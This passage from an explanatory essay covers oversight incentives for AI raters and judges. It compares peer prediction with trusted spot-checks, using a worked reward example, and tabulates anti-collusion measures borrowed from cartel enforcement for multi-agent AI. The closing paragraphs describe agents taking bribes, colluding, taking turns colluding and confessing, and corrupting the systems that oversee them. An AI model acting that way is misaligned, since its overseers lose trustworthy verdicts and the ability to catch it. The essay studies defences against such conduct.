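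Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme. With some probability, a trusted evaluator also assesses the item, and the rater earns the reward only if they agree. If the evaluator doesn't assess the item, the rater earns the reward automatically. In a course where students grade one another's work, the trusted evaluator might be a teaching assistant, who is unbiased but can make mistakes. They show that this scheme gives stronger incentives for careful and honest work than a large set of peer-prediction methods, while using the trusted evaluators less.

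The example suggests how that can happen. Suppose the reward is 100, careful work takes effort worth 5 to the rater, and the trusted evaluator is also right 90% of the time. Under the simple scheme, careful work raises the chance of agreeing with the evaluator from 58% to 82%. This increases the rater's reward by an average of 24 on each checked item, so the developer has to check only about 21% of items to make careful work worth the effort, whatever the other raters do.

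Now suppose the developer also pays for agreement on the unchecked items, and all the other raters pick the longer answer. Careful work still gains 24 on a checked item, but it loses 42 on an unchecked one, because a careful rater agrees with the others only 58% of the time, while a rater who picks the longer answer always agrees. The trusted evaluator now has to check about 71% of items before careful work pays better, more than three times as many as without the payments for agreement.

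AI judges can cause a similar problem without coordinating. A developer that selected judges for agreeing with one another would favour those that shared the most common blind spots. Checking against a trusted verdict avoids this, but it does not fully prevent bribery. At a check rate of 21%, a rater who lies about an item risks at most 21 points of expected reward, so a larger bribe would still work.

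### Measures borrowed from the fight against cartels

Governments have long experience breaking up groups that benefit from cooperating in secret. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts anti-collusion methods into five types and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

| Measure | Use against human collusion | Proposed version for AI agents |
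|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel | Reduce an agent's reward or restrict its tools and access |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN, one of the truck makers, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel | Spare the first agent that reports collusion, or reward agents that detect it |
| Monitoring and audits | Regulators screen electricity prices for suspicious patterns | Record messages and actions, and audit some at random |
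| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection | Limit communication, shuffle agents between groups and use different models |
| Governance | Agencies rotate staff who might grow too close to an industry | Rotate overseer models, and keep control of them away from the team that trains the agents |

Idowu and colleagues ran no experiments and describe their work as mainly conceptual. The clearest evidence they cite for sanctions is a simulation in which pricing algorithms learned to collude. Penalising prices above the market average sharply reduced collusion, which approached zero as the penalty grew. But an above-average price is easy to see, whereas a false verdict looks like an honest one until somebody re-checks it, so sanctions in oversight would depend on how many verdicts the principal re-checks.

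Penalties, monitoring and rewards for reporting may also work less well on AI. A developer can copy or slightly alter a penalised model at almost no cost, whereas a company can't easily return under a new name after a heavy fine. Monitors may mistake correlated errors for coordination. Rewards for reporting could encourage agents to make false accusations, or to take turns colluding and confessing.

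Random audits and rotating overseers look more promising because neither requires the principal to prove intent to collude, although rotating models within one family would achieve little. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might manipulate or corrupt the AI systems that oversee them. Re-checks by an overseer that the agents can't contact or influence would reduce this risk, provided they also can't alter the records it reads.
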